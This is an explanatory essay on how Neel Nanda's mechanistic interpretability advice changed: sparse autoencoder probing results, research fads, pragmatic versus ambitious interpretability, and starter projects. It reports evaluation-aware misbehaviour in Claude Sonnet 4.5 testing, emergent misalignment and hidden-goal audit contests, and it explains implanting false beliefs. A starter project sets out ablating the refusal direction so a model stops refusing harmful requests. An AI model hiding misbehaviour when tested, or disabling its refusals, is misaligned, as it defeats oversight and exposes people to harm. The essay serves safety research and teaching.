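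Two later studies suggest the same thing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with papers published that year, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, which is a problem for a novice who can judge the writing better than the idea. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed cheap experiments based on recent papers, and were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

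This supports Nanda's advice to borrow a mentor's judgement and suggests a limit to his trick of checking one model with another. The trick works for facts because, as Rob Wiblin noticed, different models rarely invent the same false details. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes research tasks on which people and AI agents can all miss the same error, so a second model would be little help.

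## Which research problems were dropped and which replaced them

Nanda withdrew his recommendation of the problem list more than a year before he published the new guide. On 19 July 2024 he added a note to its introduction, describing the list as "fairly out of date" and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on. He gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which he then considered one of the more interesting areas, as an example of what it lacked. By September 2025 he was also advising newcomers against the most common kind of SAE research.

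### The test that sparse autoencoders failed

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a given number of active features. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team learned little this way, because it was unclear what a lower but non-zero error meant. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against them.

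In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, ran a different kind of test, comparing SAEs with a simple method on a practical task at which SAEs ought to do well. The task was to detect prompts in which the user wants to cause harm, even when the user has added a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying.

The simple method was an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues compared it with a probe that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the ordinary probe to pick up some accidental patterns in its training data. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be more likely to learn the concept itself, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

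They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request that the model just had to repeat in capitals. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

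Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored only 0.002 lower than the first probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded some of the information the first probe used.

SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and all the questions were in the harmless set. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. This also helped the ordinary probe, so the results slightly understate the value of SAEs. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which Nanda also co-authored, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers recalled that promising results for SAEs had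 repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare SAEs with.

One critic objected that the harmful-intent experiment really tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if SAEs found those concepts perfectly. Smith and colleagues had similar doubts, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The objection applies less to the probe on rebuilt activations, which could use any number of features and still did worse.

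Smith and colleagues also relied on other groups' disappointing results from using SAEs for probing, steering and making models forget things. They gave SAE research lower priority, kept SAEs as a tool, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) got around the problem of unknown features by testing SAEs on artificial data whose features were known. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

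### Three fads

In the 2025 guide, Nanda defined a fad as a line of research that is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into many limitations and is then left behind. He warned that newcomers who catch up by reading often don't notice that the field has moved on. He named three fads, all of which he had worked on.

Nanda dropped the problem of interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, an area that included his own work on grokking. He thought the field had already learned the main lesson, that such models are sometimes interpretable. He doubted that more specific findings would carry over to real models, because the toy models were so artificial. This category had the most recorded work in Bailey's spreadsheet.

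The second was finding circuits by intervening on a model's components, as researchers had done with the John and Mary sentence. Once they had found the few heads responsible for a task, Nanda wrote, there "wasn't really a 'what next?'" The heads and layers often had no single clear meaning, and researchers lacked the tools to look inside them. In 2023 he had wanted researchers to work out many more circuits by hand, but now he thought they had done more than enough of this, and that a new circuit had to reveal something deeper about the model.

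The third was incremental SAE research, which he admitted was the most controversial choice. He meant small improvements to SAE design, and papers that applied SAEs to some task just to see what happened. This work had made sense when SAEs might have transformed the field, but he thought that time had passed.

| Fad | Closest category in the problem list | Related work Nanda still encouraged |
|---|---|---|
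| Toy models trained on algorithmic tasks | Algorithmic tasks | None named |
| Finding circuits by intervening on components | Circuits in real language models | Learning activation patching; attribution graphs |
| Incremental SAE research | None (superposition is the nearest) | New ways to break down activations; fixes for known flaws; SAEs as a tool for exploring |

Attribution graphs are a newer way to study circuits. The researcher replaces parts of the model with an approximation built from more meaningful units, similar to SAE features, and then traces which units influence which on a particular prompt. Nanda thought there was still more to learn from this approach.

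Nanda told readers to ignore the list of fads during their first throwaway projects, when the aim is only to learn, and to treat it as advice after that, since he might be wrong or their idea might be an exception.

Nanda did not describe toy language models, which were among his favourite subjects in 2022, as a fad. But three months later, Google DeepMind left toy models and very small language models, including GPT-2 Small, off its list of good default subjects. The team thought researchers could too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise, and wanted a stronger justification for such projects.

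### What the guide recommended instead

In 2022 modular addition appealed to researchers partly because they knew the right answer. By 2025 they could have the same advantage with a large language model by training it to have a hidden property and then trying to find that property. For example, they can implant a false belief by generating many fictional documents in which the belief is true and training the model on them.

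Nanda's favourite example was a contest in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Teams using interpretability finished first and third, and a team without access to the model's internals finished second. Nanda called the result "a bit ambiguous" but liked the method. Google DeepMind pointed out that the method had a weakness because the teams also had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so they could do much of the investigation with a good search tool.

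He also recommended studying strange behaviour that researchers had not deliberately trained into a model. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. One group traced this partly to SAE features associated with film villains, the kind of exploratory use of SAEs that Nanda still encouraged. A group that included Nanda found that the model could have learned only the narrow behaviour, but that this solution was in some sense less efficient and less stable.

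Automated interpretability, in which language models do some of the research, continues a category from the 2022 list. Nanda thought models had become good enough for it to work. In one day, one of his trainees had used GPT-5 to build a working agent that looked for differences between two models. Other agents could solve contests to find a model's hidden goal.

He also thought the field was neglecting reasoning models. Most interpretability techniques study the computation behind a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, each sampled partly at random. One mistake along the way can change the answer, and patching a single activation reveals little about how this happens.

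In a companion post to *A Pragmatic Vision*, Google DeepMind described a method that treats sentences as the units instead. To measure how much a sentence matters, the researcher lets the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If 40 of the first set and 85 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence raised the chance of success by about 45 percentage points. The method works only on reasoning written in words, and the team thought the field would probably move to models that reason in vectors eventually.

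Another project supervised by the team compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The base model could also backtrack if someone wrote "Wait" for it, but it was bad at identifying when to. The researchers therefore let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

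### Two starter projects

One of the first projects that Nanda suggested was to replicate and extend *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper he co-wrote. It proposes that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. The reader collects activations *h* for harmful and harmless requests and takes the difference between the averages, much as in the happiness exercise:

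*r* = mean *h*(harmful) − mean *h*(harmless)

The reader then scales *r* to length 1, which gives *r̂*, and removes that direction from every activation while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

The term in brackets is the activation's component along *r̂*. The subtraction sets it to zero and leaves everything at right angles to *r̂* unchanged. If the claim is right, the edited model should stop refusing harmful requests, and adding *r* to an unedited model should make it refuse harmless ones. As a check, removing a random direction instead should have neither effect.

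Nanda noted that extensions vary a lot in difficulty. Testing refusal in a new model is easy because the reader can reuse the same requests. Looking for a direction that controls another behaviour is harder because the reader must first build a new dataset.

A more open-ended project uses "taboo" models made by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues. Each was trained to give hints about a secret word without using it, as in the party game. Nanda told readers to try as many ways of finding the word as they could.

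The simplest is to ask for hints and guess. The reader can also write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret word is", and let the model continue. A third way is the logit lens, which takes the residual stream *h* at a middle layer and applies the step that the model normally uses only at the end:

scores = *W* · norm(*h*)

Here norm rescales the activation, and *W* is the matrix that turns the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. If the secret word is "moon", that token may score highly halfway through the model even though the model never writes it. The reader can also look for SAE features that are active while the model gives its hints.

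With several such models, the reader can count how often each method finds the right word. Methods that use the model's internals may do worse than those that don't. Google DeepMind reported that the most effective known way to extract secrets from models was to write the start of the model's answer. For readers who wanted a harder project, Nanda suggested training a model with a more complicated secret.

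### Why Nanda gave up on complete reverse engineering

Nanda made these choices because his goal had changed. In 2022 he wanted to know which algorithms a network runs between input and output. In the 2025 guide he wrote that the dream of reverse engineering a whole model into something a human can understand "seems basically doomed".

His reason was that he thought a model has some readable high-level structure that drives its important actions, followed by a very long tail of increasingly obscure rules of thumb and biases. In the Eiffel Tower example, the step that retrieves "Paris" is readable structure. A slight general preference for European capitals belongs to the tail, and thousands of similar tendencies may each move the answer a little. A researcher can ignore nearly all of them when explaining why the model said "Paris", but not when trying to guarantee that the model will never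 deceive its users. As Rob Wiblin put it to Nanda, the deception could be in the 1% that nobody understands.

Google DeepMind gave some evidence for the long tail. A larger SAE finds new concepts that a smaller one had left in its error, and the remaining error shows no sign of disappearing. The backup heads that disrupt deletion experiments were another obstacle. But the team added that its change of direction did not depend on this picture of networks. Partial understanding had already proved useful, which gave the team a simpler reason to change.

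Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, largely because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without anything close to a full explanation of the model, and SAEs did no better than the simple vector. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, though it thought this unlikely.

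The December 2025 posts, which Nanda linked from the top of the guide, turned this into a general method called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. They try the simplest methods first and normally give an open-ended exploration about two weeks to produce something testable. The companion post also proposed that researchers investigate whether a model was scheming or confused when it took a particular harmful action, rather than try to show that a model is safe in general.

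Nanda told Wiblin that he had gone from seeing a low chance that the field would be an "incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He had not become more pessimistic about the field as a whole.

### The case for staying ambitious

Four days after the December posts, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer can make a lot of progress this way and still misunderstand what the program does, which a proper debugger would reveal at once. Gao thought a full explanation would matter most when two possibilities look the same from outside, such as an honest model and a scheming one, and that it would also help researchers predict whether a safety method that works today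 will keep working on very different systems.

Gao disputed that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. Researchers can delete everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still performs the task. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Gao's best evidence was a comparison with the John and Mary circuit, which has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and leaves out the MLP layers. Gao and his colleagues had explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the older work explained an existing model. He guessed that the technique could be extended to existing models, but Nanda's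 objection applies to that extension, because a model trained to be simple may have much less of a long tail.

One commenter argued that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermined it. If Gao would settle for good but incomplete explanations, the commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious. Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a limit of pragmatic methods. Developers who use a warning signal to decide which models to keep may select models that hide the problem, whereas a deeper explanation might let them fix the cause.

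A critic of the Google DeepMind post went further and doubted that anyone can plan important discoveries by their expected usefulness, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. In the post's appendix, the team replied to a similar objection that this "might be true" and that its own members disagreed. But it expected most researchers to be drawn to curiosity-driven work anyway, so it wanted the next person who joined the field to be more pragmatic.

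The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind called ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and did not want it to stop. Gao conceded that full understanding might be impossible, and thanked Nanda for comments on a draft. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both published later that month, credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in real behaviour and data, but argues that each side misses something.

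*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 literature review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, brought many of these views together. It shares its title with Kunvar's version of the problem list. Nanda was a coauthor, along with researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and several universities. Sharkey and colleagues describe studying a network's mechanisms as a means to practical and scientific goals, which is compatible with the views of both camps. Nanda recommended the review to newcomers as a survey, but warned that "opinionated and disagreeable researchers" had written their own sections and that readers shouldn't defer to it too much.

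### Neurons reconsidered

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in MLP layers were as sparse a set of units as SAE features. This challenged an assumption behind both SAEs and Nanda's criticism of circuits. Because of superposition, many researchers had expected a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things, and had built SAEs to find more meaningful units. The paper instead traced circuits directly through the neurons, which could take much less compute because it doesn't require training a second network.

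The finding weakens one of Nanda's reasons for abandoning circuits, that their parts often have no clear meaning, although he was thinking mainly of attention heads and whole layers. It weakens his case against complete reverse engineering much less. Even if 90% of neurons had one main function each, a model with 100,000 neurons would still have 10,000 without one, and the other 90,000 could have minor functions too. Even if researchers could interpret every neuron, they would still have to explain how the neurons work together, including the many small effects.
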